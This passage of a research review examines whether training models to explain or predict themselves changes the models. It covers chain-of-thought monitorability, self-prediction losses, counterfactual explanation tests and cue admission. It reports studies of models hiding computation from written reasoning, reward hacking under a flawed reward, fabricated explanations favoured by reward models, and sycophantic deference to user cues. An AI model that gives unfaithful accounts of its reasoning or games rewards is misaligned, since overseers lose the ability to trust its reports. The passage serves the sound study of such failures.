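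The other steps can still matter. If the library solver almost always adds 42 to 126, writing the addition barely changes its chance of reaching 168, so the step has almost no advantage even though the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues make the same observation about a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any starting point. Their method finds the moments when the outcome was in doubt, but it can't show whether the model uses its written steps or would have reached the same answer without them.

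Another of their experiments comes closer to that question. They gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model 100 everyday moral disputes, with and without a cue suggesting who was in the right. The model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time with the cue and 37% without it. With the cue, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The cue had usually settled the answer before the model wrote its reasoning. Training a model to name such a cue would address this directly, but training it to write clearly might only produce a clearer argument for an answer it had already settled on.

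None of these models had gone through legibility training, so the study doesn't show whether the prover-verifier game makes influential steps easier or harder to identify. Running the same resampling test on a prover before and after the game would help answer that.

### How other training changes written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can become less informative even when training has no transparency objective. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how different stages of training affect the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can use such evidence to identify features of the model's behaviour, such as whether an action will cause harm. The study measures it indirectly, by testing how well the model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how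 well it can control what its written reasoning looks like. Better scores on either test suggest that the text is a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

Better text prediction in the base model and some changes in architecture improved models' ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be more able to work without written steps.

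The evidence on control is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that in two families of openly available models, control over the reasoning fell quickly as training continued past the base model. The later study found that reinforcement learning can increase control, so the effect may depend on the model or the kind of training.

These findings make the translator's weakness more serious. A solver that can do more of its computation in its activations may leave less of it in the text, which is all the translator receives. In the joint game, a prover that doesn't need to write out its steps could produce a legible proof with little loss of accuracy, because it would no longer rely on the proof to reach its answer. A smaller legibility tax in future models could therefore be a sign that the main computation no longer happens in the legible text.

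Shortening a model's reasoning can also make it reflect the model's answer less accurately (lower faithfulness) without reducing how much a reader can learn from it (monitorability). *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to reason more briefly. Faithfulness mostly fell, but monitorability usually did not. In one example, the model's reasoning became about 70% shorter and no longer matched its output, but it was just as useful to a monitor as before. Where monitorability fell, the drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning had become, not on its final length.

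*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable can make it less informative about how a model reaches its decisions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an objective that instead rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output, without using a monitor in the reward. Training with this objective made reasoning more useful to monitors in three models whose reasoning had become less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses in models without that problem.

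The training also made the written reasoning measurably influence the final answer more often. A model can earn a reward for informative reasoning either by describing its existing computation better or by coming to depend more on the steps it writes. The increased influence suggests that at least some of the improvement came from greater dependence on those steps. An operator would welcome this change in the model's computation, but it makes the new text weaker evidence for someone auditing the earlier model.

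## Self-prediction as an extra task

Self-prediction makes it easier to study whether training improves a network's description of its computation or changes the computation itself. The network does its main task and also learns to output the values of its own activations. Running the network supplies the correct values, so nobody has to label data, and experimenters can check every prediction exactly.

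However, those correct values are a moving target. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small classifiers on the sum

loss = w_c L_c + (w_s / n)(â − a)²

L_c is the classification loss, a is a list of n activations inside the network, and â is the network's prediction of them. The ratio of w_s to w_c corresponds to λ. Both a and â depend on the network's weights, so the second term can fall because the predictions improve or because the activations become easier to predict. The group notes that nothing in the loss favours either one.

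### A lower loss without better predictions

Suppose one hidden unit has an activation of 2 for half of all inputs and 6 for the other half, and the prediction head can output only a single constant. The best constant is the mean, 4, and the average loss is then the variance of the activation:

½(2 − 4)² + ½(6 − 4)² = 4

Suppose we now multiply the activation by 0.1 and the weights that lead out of the unit by 10. The next layer receives the same input as before, so every answer stays the same. But the activation is now 0.2 or 0.6, the best constant prediction is 0.4, and the loss is 0.04. The loss is a hundred times smaller, although the head still can't predict which inputs produce the higher value. Dividing the loss by the variance of the activation would show that the head hasn't improved, since the result is 1 in both cases.

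Gradient training directly pushes activations closer together. Suppose the model predicts an activation of 4 for two inputs whose actual activations are 6 and 2. On the first input, the gradient raises the prediction and lowers the activation by equal amounts. On the second, it lowers the prediction and raises the activation. If training could adjust these values directly with a step size of 0.1, the two changes to the prediction would cancel, while the activations would move to 5.6 and 2.4. The squared-error loss would drop from 4 to 2.56.

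A stop-gradient on the target removes this route. The activations stay at 2 and 6, and the loss stays at 4, as it should for a head that has learned nothing. If the head takes the backbone's activations as input, gradients from the prediction can still change the backbone unless a second stop-gradient blocks them.

### Simpler classifiers

Premakumar's group did not use a stop-gradient, because they wanted to know whether networks would become easier to predict. They tested three kinds of classifier and trained each version ten times from different starting weights.

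| Task | Activations to predict | Auxiliary weights | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | one hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 | marginal in most versions |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | an added hidden layer of 2,000 units, and its input | 0.5, 1, 2 | no improvement |
| IMDB (film reviews) | one hidden layer of 128 units | 100, 500 | slight improvement |

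They measured complexity in two ways, after removing the outputs used for self-prediction. The first was the spread of the weights in the final layer. A narrow spread means that many weights are close to zero, so the network can nearly ignore some of its inputs.

The second measure was the local learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold, which roughly measures how many directions of change in the weights make the network worse. The simplified lender's network has two weights, but its score on the training data depends only on their sum, w₁ + w₂. Only one direction matters, so the coefficient is ½, compared with 1 if both weights mattered separately. Real networks are too large for an exact calculation, so the group estimated the coefficient by taking small random steps around the trained weights and measuring how much the classification loss rose.

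Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three tasks. The learning coefficient fell further as the auxiliary weight increased, except in the smallest MNIST networks. Those networks, with 64 or 128 hidden units, often failed to learn the digits at all when the auxiliary weight was 20 or 50, which made their coefficients meaningless. The spread of weights followed the auxiliary weight less closely, and on CIFAR-10 it showed no steady trend.

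Rescaling alone cannot explain these results. This argument is not in the paper, but it follows from the toy case. Shrinking the activations while keeping the answers the same requires larger outgoing weights, which would widen the final layer's weight distribution, but the group found it narrower. The activations may still have shrunk somewhat if the networks also became less confident. For example, if the activations halve and the outgoing weights fall by a fifth, every class score falls to 40% of its old value. The highest score stays the highest, so accuracy doesn't change, but the probabilities move closer together. Comparing the size of the class scores before and after self-prediction would show whether this happened.

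Another possibility is that the networks became more repetitive. Four hidden units that carry the same signal, each with an outgoing weight of 0.25, can replace one unit with a weight of 1 and three unused units. The output is the same, the weights are less spread out, and a head can predict all four activations after learning one pattern. This would change the network internally, but it wouldn't necessarily make its decisions easier for a person to understand.

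The lower learning coefficients are also less certain than they look. Training on the sum of two losses ends near a minimum of the sum, which may not be a minimum of the classification loss. Nearby weights could then classify better, which would lower the estimate even if the network were no simpler. The researchers acknowledge this problem for networks trained with too much weight on the auxiliary loss, but it could also affect the others to a smaller degree. They also chose the sampling settings partly by eye.

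In the MNIST network, as the paper describes it, the final layer receives the hidden layer's activations and must also output them. It could in principle reach a low prediction loss by copying them, without the network becoming simpler. The simplification may therefore happen before the final layer learns to copy. The comparison networks had no extra task, so an informative control would train a network to predict the activations of a separate, fixed network. If that narrowed the weight distribution as much, the cause would be the additional regression task rather than the changing target.

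### Networks that predict their own attention

In a second study, *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested whether self-prediction makes a network easier for other networks to read. Their image classifiers used attention, a mechanism that sets how strongly each part of an image influences the processing of the others. Graziano, who also worked on the previous study, has proposed that the human brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema. To build an artificial version, the researchers trained the network to predict its own attention values, with a weight of 0.95 on the main task and 0.05 on the prediction.

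The researchers recorded attention values from one network, the sender, and shuffled half of the recordings. A second network, the receiver, had to tell the real recordings from the shuffled ones. After the receiver's own training on images, they froze all its weights except those in the last block. The table gives the receiver's average accuracy over 27 measurements, where guessing would score 50%.

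| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| Sender without schema | 54.58% | 52.78% |

Giving only the sender a schema raised accuracy by about 18 points, while giving only the receiver one added about two. The schema had no significant effect on how well the networks classified images, so a test of classification accuracy would have missed a large change in their attention.

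Self-prediction may not have caused all of that change. The networks with a schema also had layers that switched some attention values off, and the researchers recorded the values after this step. Many regularly arranged zeros could make shuffling easier to spot. Keeping those layers but setting the weight on self-prediction to zero would separate the two explanations. Spotting shuffling is also a narrow test of readability, since a receiver can recognise a regular pattern without knowing what the sender attended to or why.

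In another experiment, two networks coloured an image together, with a penalty when both chose the same pixels in the same turn. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.91 when only one had a schema and 1.76 when neither did. When only one had a schema, that network came to colour few pixels per turn, while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the network with the schema had become more predictable to its partner. They may be right, but some of the gain in predictability could come from doing less, because a partner that colours few pixels is easy to avoid.

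### Explanations that choose the features

Predicting activations leaves it unclear which parts of the computation changed. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test using explanations in words. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to choose the odd one out of four objects in a simulated room. Some agents also learned to predict a program-generated explanation, such as that the choice was right because the object had a unique colour. The agents didn't receive the explanations as input and didn't have to use them when choosing.

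In one experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by attending to any of the three. Some agents learned explanations that mentioned only colour, others only shape and others only texture. In the test, a different object was unique in each feature.

Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Agents trained with explanations chose by the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time. There were only three runs per condition, but the effect is large. Choosing by any of the features earned the same reward during training, so the explanations alone determined which of these computations the agents learned.

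The same kind of freedom let the lender's network swap the postcode for the branch. It could also affect the lender who trains on loan officers' notes. If income and postcode were interchangeable in the training data, a network that learned to cite income might start to base its decisions on income. Its report would then be faithful, but only because training had changed the network to match it.

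In other experiments by the group, explanations tied to the agent's own behaviour helped much more than ones that described objects in the room, and irrelevant ones didn't help. Supplying explanations as input didn't help either. In the three-dimensional rooms, agents without explanations performed near chance on the basic task, while agents that predicted them succeeded more than 90% of the time.

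The program generated the explanations using the rules of the task but no information about how the agent made its choices. They are therefore more like the loan officers' notes than a self-description checked against the agent's computation. This makes the result more worrying for transparency, because an explanation can change what a model does even if it wasn't true of the model at the start of training.

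### Self-prediction in language models

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in language models, in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. A language model computes a hidden state at each token and uses it to predict the next token. The researchers added a small network that predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. They put a stop-gradient on the target but let the error travel back through the prediction into the whole model. Their goal was to improve performance, and they discard the small network when the model runs normally, so it never serves as a report.

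In one experiment, researchers trained an ordinary model and a self-predicting one on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Both chose a legal next turn every time on familiar kinds of route. But the effective number of dimensions in the hidden states was 160.1 for the ordinary model and 52.7 for the self-predicting one. When the researchers forced random detours on unfamiliar trips, 85% of the ordinary model's routes were valid, compared with 95% of the self-predicting model's.

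Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can have the same effect without self-prediction. One model trained this way had 57.7 effective dimensions and also completed 95% of the detours. A related method for predicting several tokens raised the number of dimensions to 215.8, so looking further ahead doesn't always compress the hidden states.

At a larger scale, the benefits were small. The group trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Self-prediction raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by about 3%, from 10.52 to between 10.83 and 10.88. Average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests was 58.82% without self-prediction and 58.79% or 59.21% with it, depending on how many steps ahead the model predicted.

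Their tests of the stop-gradient fit the toy case. On a collection of short stories, removing the stop-gradient from the target slightly lowered the self-prediction loss, but the hidden states were no better at predicting later words. On arithmetic puzzles and a path-finding task, high accuracy depended on keeping it. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical account of the same technique in reinforcement learning, where researchers use it to prevent collapse, in which the internal states become easy to predict because they no longer carry much information.

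The loss can also be misleading when it rises. Late in the training of the larger models, the error in predicting hidden states rose while the small network's guesses about the next five tokens kept improving. Teoh and colleagues suspect that the scale or geometry of the hidden states had changed. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identifies another reason the hidden-state and next-token losses can differ, which is that hidden states can change in directions that don't affect the output layer's prediction of the next token.

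*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) has since used the same objective, also to shape the backbone. But nobody seems to have repeated Premakumar's experiment on an already trained large language model, leaving the target free to change and measuring complexity before and after. Teoh and colleagues list adding their objective to already trained models as future work.

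Researchers have also trained finished models to predict a different target, their own behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach three open models to answer questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. This training can also change the behaviour being predicted. A model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases can score 95% by always predicting no change, so a model could improve its score by changing its answer less often. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule based only on how often each outcome occurs, which serves the same purpose as dividing by the variance when the target is activations.

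They also calculated most of the training labels once, from the original model, so the model could not earn reward by changing its behaviour to match its predictions. Recalculating the labels during training made no significant difference, probably because the LoRA adapters changed the models' behaviour only slightly. The models got better at predicting themselves, but often not through special access to their own workings. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although another pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction.

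### Whether the change is desirable

Premakumar and colleagues regard the simplification as a benefit. They argue that a network that has made itself easy to predict should also be easier for others to predict, and compare this to lions that hunt together by anticipating each other's moves. Farrell and colleagues provide some evidence for this view, and Lampinen's agents gained abilities they did not develop from reward alone. An operator may want a simpler model with a true report.

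But it is still a different model, so a regulator can learn little from it about last year's network. Researchers studying what ordinary training produces, including hidden shortcuts, have the same problem, because the extra objective may remove the behaviour they hoped to find. For example, Lampinen's agents favoured colour after ordinary training, but researchers could not have discovered this bias by studying an agent trained to explain its choices by shape.

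The benefit also depends on who chooses the explanation. The agents followed whichever feature the training explanations described, shape or texture. Lampinen and colleagues warn that some domains may be too complex for simple explanations, and that forcing a system to follow them could do harm. They think their method is less risky because the agent only has to predict the explanation.

Some evidence also suggests that hard-to-predict activations can be a sign of useful work. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, inserted a layer into a frozen 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The layer compressed the hidden states and measured how much information each one contained that the earlier ones did not predict. When the model wrote one right and one wrong solution to a school mathematics problem, the solution with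 less predictable states was more likely to be right. On a harder set of problems, where the model assigned the wrong solution a higher probability, this pattern held for difficult questions but not for easy ones.

A self-prediction loss could therefore penalise some of the computation that hard problems require. It doesn't necessarily do so, since Teoh's objective raised accuracy on arithmetic puzzles from 33.1% to 54.8%. However, Teoh's predictor receives the next token, so it doesn't penalise a hidden state for containing new information from that token. Herrmann's measure counts such information as unpredictable. Premakumar's tasks, which use digits, photographs and film reviews, are probably too easy to reveal such a penalty.

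## Self-explanation: does the model change, and does its account keep up?

A model can learn to say which parts of a question its answer depended on, rather than to predict its own activations. Researchers can test these statements counterfactually, by changing parts of the question and checking whether the answer changes. The same test can also show whether the model's behaviour changed during training.

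### The counterfactual test

The test uses a cue, a piece of the input that may sway the model without being good evidence for an answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes the line "Hint: A", and the model answers A. The experimenter asks how the answer would change without the hint, and the model replies that it would change to C. The experimenter then deletes the hint and runs the model again. If the model answers C, the explanation passes. If it still answers A, the explanation fails because it attributed an influence to the hint that the hint didn't have.

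Comparing a model's answers with and without a hint can miss the hint's influence, because a model that follows every hint will sometimes give the hinted answer without one. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running each question with hints towards two different answers. It counts the model as influenced only if its answer follows the hint both times.

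The most capable models do fairly well without special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics. Reading a model's explanation made its behaviour 11–37% easier to predict on the paper's normalised scale, but 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading. Small models do much worse. Guo and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model a few examples and asked it for explanations, and only 14–18% were exactly right.

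### Learning to describe an earlier self

Guo's group trained that model, Qwen3-8B, to explain itself. Before training, they ran it on each question with and without the cue and turned the two answers into a correct explanation, such as "the response would change to C". These labels stayed fixed, so they always described the original model. The loss was

loss = error on the original model's explanations + λ × divergence from the original model's answers

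The second term is an output anchor. The group set λ to 1 in the main runs and to 0 for comparison. They trained a separate model for each of three tasks.

| Task | Cue | Possible behaviour | Disagreements resolved towards the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | a hint naming an answer | A, B, C or D | 79% |
| Personal disputes posted on Reddit | an instruction that frames the story in the first or third person | writer at fault or not | 82% |
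| Requests, some of them harmful | an instruction that gives the user a role, such as sex-education teacher | comply or refuse | 63% |

Training on explanations alone changed the model's answers a great deal. In the multiple-choice task, the group counted behaviour as unchanged only if the model gave its original answer both with and without the hint. Without the anchor, behaviour was unchanged on only about 54% of questions by the end of training. Most of the drift came in the first 1,000 steps, and almost all of it affected answers to questions with a hint, so learning to describe the effect of hints changed how the model responded to them. With the anchor, the unchanged share settled at about 86%.

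The last column of the table covers questions where the original and trained models behave differently, so an explanation can't be right about both. With the anchor, the explanations usually fitted the trained model, even though every label had described the original. Across all held-out multiple-choice questions, they matched the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time (the Orig score) and the trained model's about 88% of the time (the Self score). Guo and colleagues call this pattern introspective coupling.

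In this experiment, the explanations fitted the reshaped model better with the anchor and the original model better without it. An auditor who used the anchored model's explanations to understand the original model would get wrong explanations for more than a fifth of the questions.

The group tested whether the trained model scored well on itself because its behaviour had become easier to describe, as can happen when networks predict their own activations. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to explain the trained model. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, which was no better than the trained model had been at explaining the original and well below the trained model's score on itself. The trained model also did well both on questions where the hint mattered and on those where it didn't, so it hadn't just learned to give one reply. The multiple-choice result held in four other models,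 with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

### When explanations follow behaviour

A very weak anchor was enough to produce coupling. When the group varied λ across five orders of magnitude, coupling appeared at about 0.005, the same value at which drift fell sharply. They proposed that coupling depends on the labels matching the model's current behaviour throughout training.

They tested this by rewriting the labels at every step to describe the current model, then replacing a fixed share with random wrong answers. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right, but both scores collapsed at 60% or below. In all these runs the model kept its original behaviour on only about half the questions, so agreement with the labels mattered more than staying close to the original model.

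The 70% figure may not be a general threshold. The group ran this test at five times its usual learning rate, because at the usual rate even very noisy labels did little harm. The wrong labels were also random, so the model had no consistent false account to learn. A model might learn a consistent one, like the one in the loan officers' notes, which always cite income, even if most of its labels were right.

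Another experiment took the labels from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, while still anchoring the answers to Qwen's. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of questions. Even with every label from Llama, the trained model's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's or the original Qwen's, although the Self score fell from 88% to 69%. Coupling survived even though 53% agreement is well below the apparent threshold, possibly because the learning rate was lower.

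The strongest evidence that the explanations draw on current behaviour comes from invented questions. The group wrote nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", and taught the model an answer to each. During the same training, the model learned to explain its answers to real questions but saw no explanations for the nonsense ones. It then explained its behaviour on these nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% on nonsense questions that were not used in training.

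Part of the second result was easy to achieve. The model almost always followed the hint on new nonsense items, so it could predict that removing the hint would change its answer, unless the hint happened to match the answer it would have given without it. But the model also had to name that answer, which no label or general knowledge could supply. A model that had learned to explain itself but had never seen nonsense items explained these answers only at chance level.

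Guo's group also mixed in more ordinary training data, including chat logs, warmly worded replies, web text and blunt refusals. Each mixture changed the model's behaviour despite the anchor, and each time the explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the old. The model trained on refusal explanations and web text became less accurate, falling from 87.3% to 82.6% on school mathematics and from 54.5% to 47.8% on a test of truthfulness. The group did not train a model on web text alone, so it is unclear how much of this loss came from the explanations. A model trained on hint explanations and chat logs lost at most about two points on any test.

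Other results count against the group's hypothesis that coupling depends mainly on agreement between labels and behaviour. The gap between the Self and Orig scores widened as the learning rate rose, although both scores fell. At the lowest rate, where the model drifted little from the labels, there was no gap. Under the hypothesis, a higher learning rate should weaken coupling, because the model drifts further from the labels. Guo and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that coupling occurs "only" when labels and behaviour stay similar, but in the later version they dropped that word and called the result an open problem.

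The size of the update matters too. With LoRA adapters of rank 80 or below, the explanations didn't favour the current model, even though its behaviour still drifted. The gap appeared at rank 96 and grew up to 256. Developers often use much smaller adapters, so they can't assume their models' explanations will keep up with drift.

All of this evidence concerns a narrow kind of explanation. Each model learned about one type of cue, in a fixed format, and answered questions about that same type. The experimenters had already chosen which part of the input to ask about. In the refusal task, removing the cue so rarely turned compliance into refusal that the model never learned to predict that change. These experiments don't test whether a model can find an unexpected influence by itself, which would be far more useful to an auditor.

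### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Guo and colleagues also used activation patching. They paired two questions with the same hint, where the hint changed the model's answer to one but not the other. They saved the activations from one question and inserted them into the model's run on the other, one layer and one token at a time. They measured how far the output moved towards the first question's output, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch. They did this separately for the model's answer and its explanation.

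In the anchored model, patching tended to change the explanation most in the same places where it changed the answer most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the unanchored model and 0.20 in the original. This is causal evidence that the anchored model's answer and explanation depend on activations in the same places.

It is weaker evidence that the answer and explanation share a mechanism. Each "place" contains thousands of activations, and the two could depend on different ones. The question's text appears in both prompts, so some overlap is likely in any model that can do both tasks. The original model is a poor comparison because it could barely explain itself, which left little for patching to change. The unanchored model is a better one, but its explanations tended to describe behaviour it no longer had, so they would probably change less closely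 with its answers whether or not the two shared a mechanism.

The explanation also has to state what the model would answer without the hint, and the patching results for this part were less clear. Patching from a question where the hint mattered into one where it didn't changed this answer and the explanation together. Patching in the opposite direction showed no such relationship, and the group has no explanation for the asymmetry. The largest effects were about half the size of those in the main test, perhaps because the two prompts no longer shared the patched tokens.

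MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability*, an essay on this research programme, defines a model as introspective if its explanations have "privileged, causal self-consistency" with its mechanisms or behaviour. Patching supports the causal part of that definition for the anchored model, but it doesn't show whether training changed the main computation. The model may have learned to base its explanations on an existing computation, or training may have changed the computation and the explanations together. Comparing where patching changes the answer before and after training would help to separate these possibilities, and the group already has patching results for both models.

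### Reporting the weights behind a choice

The hint experiments test whether one input changed an answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models how much weight they gave to each of several inputs. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate the choices of 100 invented agents. For example, one agent chose between flats and another between refrigerators. Each agent compared its options on five attributes, using random weights between −100 and 100 that never appeared in the training data.

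For instance, an agent might give natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40. If flat A scores 0.9 for light and 0.5 for height, its total on these two attributes is 72 − 20 = 52. If flat B scores 0.6 and 0.1, its total is 48 − 4 = 44, so the agent prefers flat A. The researchers showed the models 50 such choices for each agent, then had them make 50 new ones and used a regression to estimate the weights the models were actually applying.

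The models could report these weights moderately well without any training in explanation, with a correlation between reported and estimated weights of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the agents and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for choices where the models had learned no special preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

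But Plunkett and colleagues report no comparison of the models' choices before and after explanation training. In the main training experiment, they describe new reports but no new decisions. In an appendix, they say they used the same regression to estimate weights "before or after introspection training", but they don't compare the two there either. So the improvement shows that the trained models could describe the earlier models' preferences better. It doesn't establish that they described their own current preferences better, or that those preferences stayed the same.

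The drift may have been small, since the explanation training used only 50 examples, one for each agent. The labels were the weights the researchers had originally chosen, which differed somewhat from the ones the models had learned, so training might have moved the models' choices closer to their reports. However, the training had no anchor, and Guo's unanchored model changed considerably. Repeating the same 5,000 choices after the explanation training would show how far the models' choices had moved, and whether they had moved closer to the reports.

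### Admitting a cue and relying on it

Other studies train models to mention a hint in their written reasoning. A model trained this way can become more open about following hints while also following them more often, so researchers need to measure both how often it follows hints and how often it says so.

Turpin and colleagues measured whether Llama 3.1 8B changed and whether its account kept up. They first trained it on reasoning that admitted the influence of two kinds of cue. Then they used reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward for following cues to wrong answers. The table gives results for cues that were not in the first stage. "Undetected" is the share of all answers in which the model followed a cue without saying so.

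| Training before the flawed reward | Admitted the cue, before | Admitted the cue, after | Undetected, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Admitting cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |
| Ignoring cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |

The first stage slightly increased how often the model followed cues, from a starting rate of about 10%, and the flawed reward then raised the rate to over 99% in all three versions. So the reward caused most of the increase, and the training in admissions affected whether a reader could see it. Accuracy on questions without cues fell from 73% to 70% in the first stage. After the flawed reward it was 63%, compared with 65% for the version with no first stage.

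The admissions also became less informative. By the end, the model admitted to a cue almost every time. This was correct, because it followed nearly every cue, but it would not help a reader pick out the affected answers in a more ordinary mix of affected and unaffected ones. Early in training, the model often said what it would otherwise have answered, while later it tended to say only that there was a hint. Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, getting a model to discuss ways of exploiting a reward might lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

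*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) builds the counterfactual test into the reward. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning and answer and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. Training favours reasoning that makes the prediction correct. If the original reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence and is trained on the rewritten version. On a logic task with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. Accuracy usually changed by only one or two points.

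Reliance on cues stayed roughly constant, partly because Hase and Potts chose a setting that kept it constant. Reasoning helps the simulator most when a cue has changed the answer in a way the simulator wouldn't otherwise predict. The method gives these examples five times the normal weight, and the model follows the cue in all of them, so training on them teaches the model to follow cues as well as to disclose doing so. Hase and Potts report that a weight above five can increase reliance, while a lower weight can both reduce reliance and improve the simulator's predictions. They also train on the model's own answers to questions without cues, which helps keep those answers stable.

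The method barely helped with cues against an answer, where a combined score for detection and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one. When the test added a cue instead of removing one, the model had to guess which cue to discuss. With more varied changes to the question, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. In two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the model's answers improved too, so the gain there came from behavioural drift. The model's answers had changed in a way that made them easier to predict, whether or not its explanations were any better.

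Both methods may also change how the model reaches the answer it explains. Turpin's group took reasoning the model had written without the cue and edited the ending to defer to the cue. They avoided reasoning written with the cue because the cue had often distorted it. The training text therefore describes a process the model hadn't followed, in which it works out its own answer and then defers to the cue.

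One of Hase and Potts's examples has the same form. A user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's doughnut, and says they think it wasn't. Before training, the model argues that it was a minor matter and agrees with the user. After training, the model argues that eating the doughnut was wrong, then says it will adjust its response to the user's opinion and gives the same answer as before. The new account passes the counterfactual test. But the opinion may have shaped the whole argument before training, and now it seems to enter at the end. If so, the account correctly describes only a new procedure that the model learned in training.

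### Rewards that judge only the text

These methods check explanations against behaviour, but most reward models, which score responses in place of a human judge, receive only the prompt and the response. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) argues that such a reward can favour fabricated explanations. A model that breaks a rule and admits it gets a lower score, but it can get full marks if it describes a legitimate method instead.

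In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was given a mathematics problem along with a set of worked solutions that included the right one, and was told not to use them. It wrote 16 responses, and the one that a reward model scored highest was kept. Compared with taking a single response, this raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Llama's weights did not change, so these differences directly reflect the reward model's preferences.

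The selected responses' advantage over prompts without the right solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so their higher accuracy doesn't mean that they relied more on the solutions. Evidence of greater reliance is clearer in a second task, where the model had to choose "his" or "her" in sentences about people with various jobs, without relying on stereotypes. Selection raised the rate of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the part of that rate due to the job title rose from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions rose much less, from 23.3% to 30.3%. Training the model on the reward model's preferences had similar effects in most comparisons.

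Their remedy, telling the reward model whether the answer changes without the forbidden information, reduced misleading explanations. It removes one way to get an undeserved reward, but the model could still increase its reward by changing its behaviour until an easy explanation is true. A developer who uses the counterfactual test as a reward therefore has to track how often the model relies on each cue, as well as how often its explanations pass.

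### Training the behaviour itself

Consistency training, by contrast, is meant to change the model's behaviour. It trains the model to give the same answer with and without the cue. In the "ignoring cues" row of Turpin's table, this training cut reliance on unfamiliar cues from 10% to 2.5% before the flawed reward, but the model also became less likely to report the influence that remained.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions of the method on two small models. All four reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones, so the models had learned to give cues less weight but not to tell which were correct. Training always placed the cue before the question, and when the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of its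 harmful influence. A model that said it ignored cues would be mostly right when the cue came before the question, but wrong when it came at the end.

Training a model to admit when it uses cues at least lets it keep using the correct ones, and lets the reader decide what to do about the wrong ones. The effect may be just as narrow, though. Hase and Potts got good results on new wordings and new datasets, but a model could still admit using a hint in one position and fail to mention it in another.

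Gupta and colleagues also found that consistency training left the mechanism in place. In both models, a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carry the cue's influence to the answer. After training, resetting these heads to their values without the cue corrected 60–91% of the errors that cues still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The same intervention could test explanations. If resetting the heads removes a hint's influence but the model's explanation still lists the hint as an influence, the explanation doesn't depend on the computation it describes.

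## Separate readers trained on a frozen model

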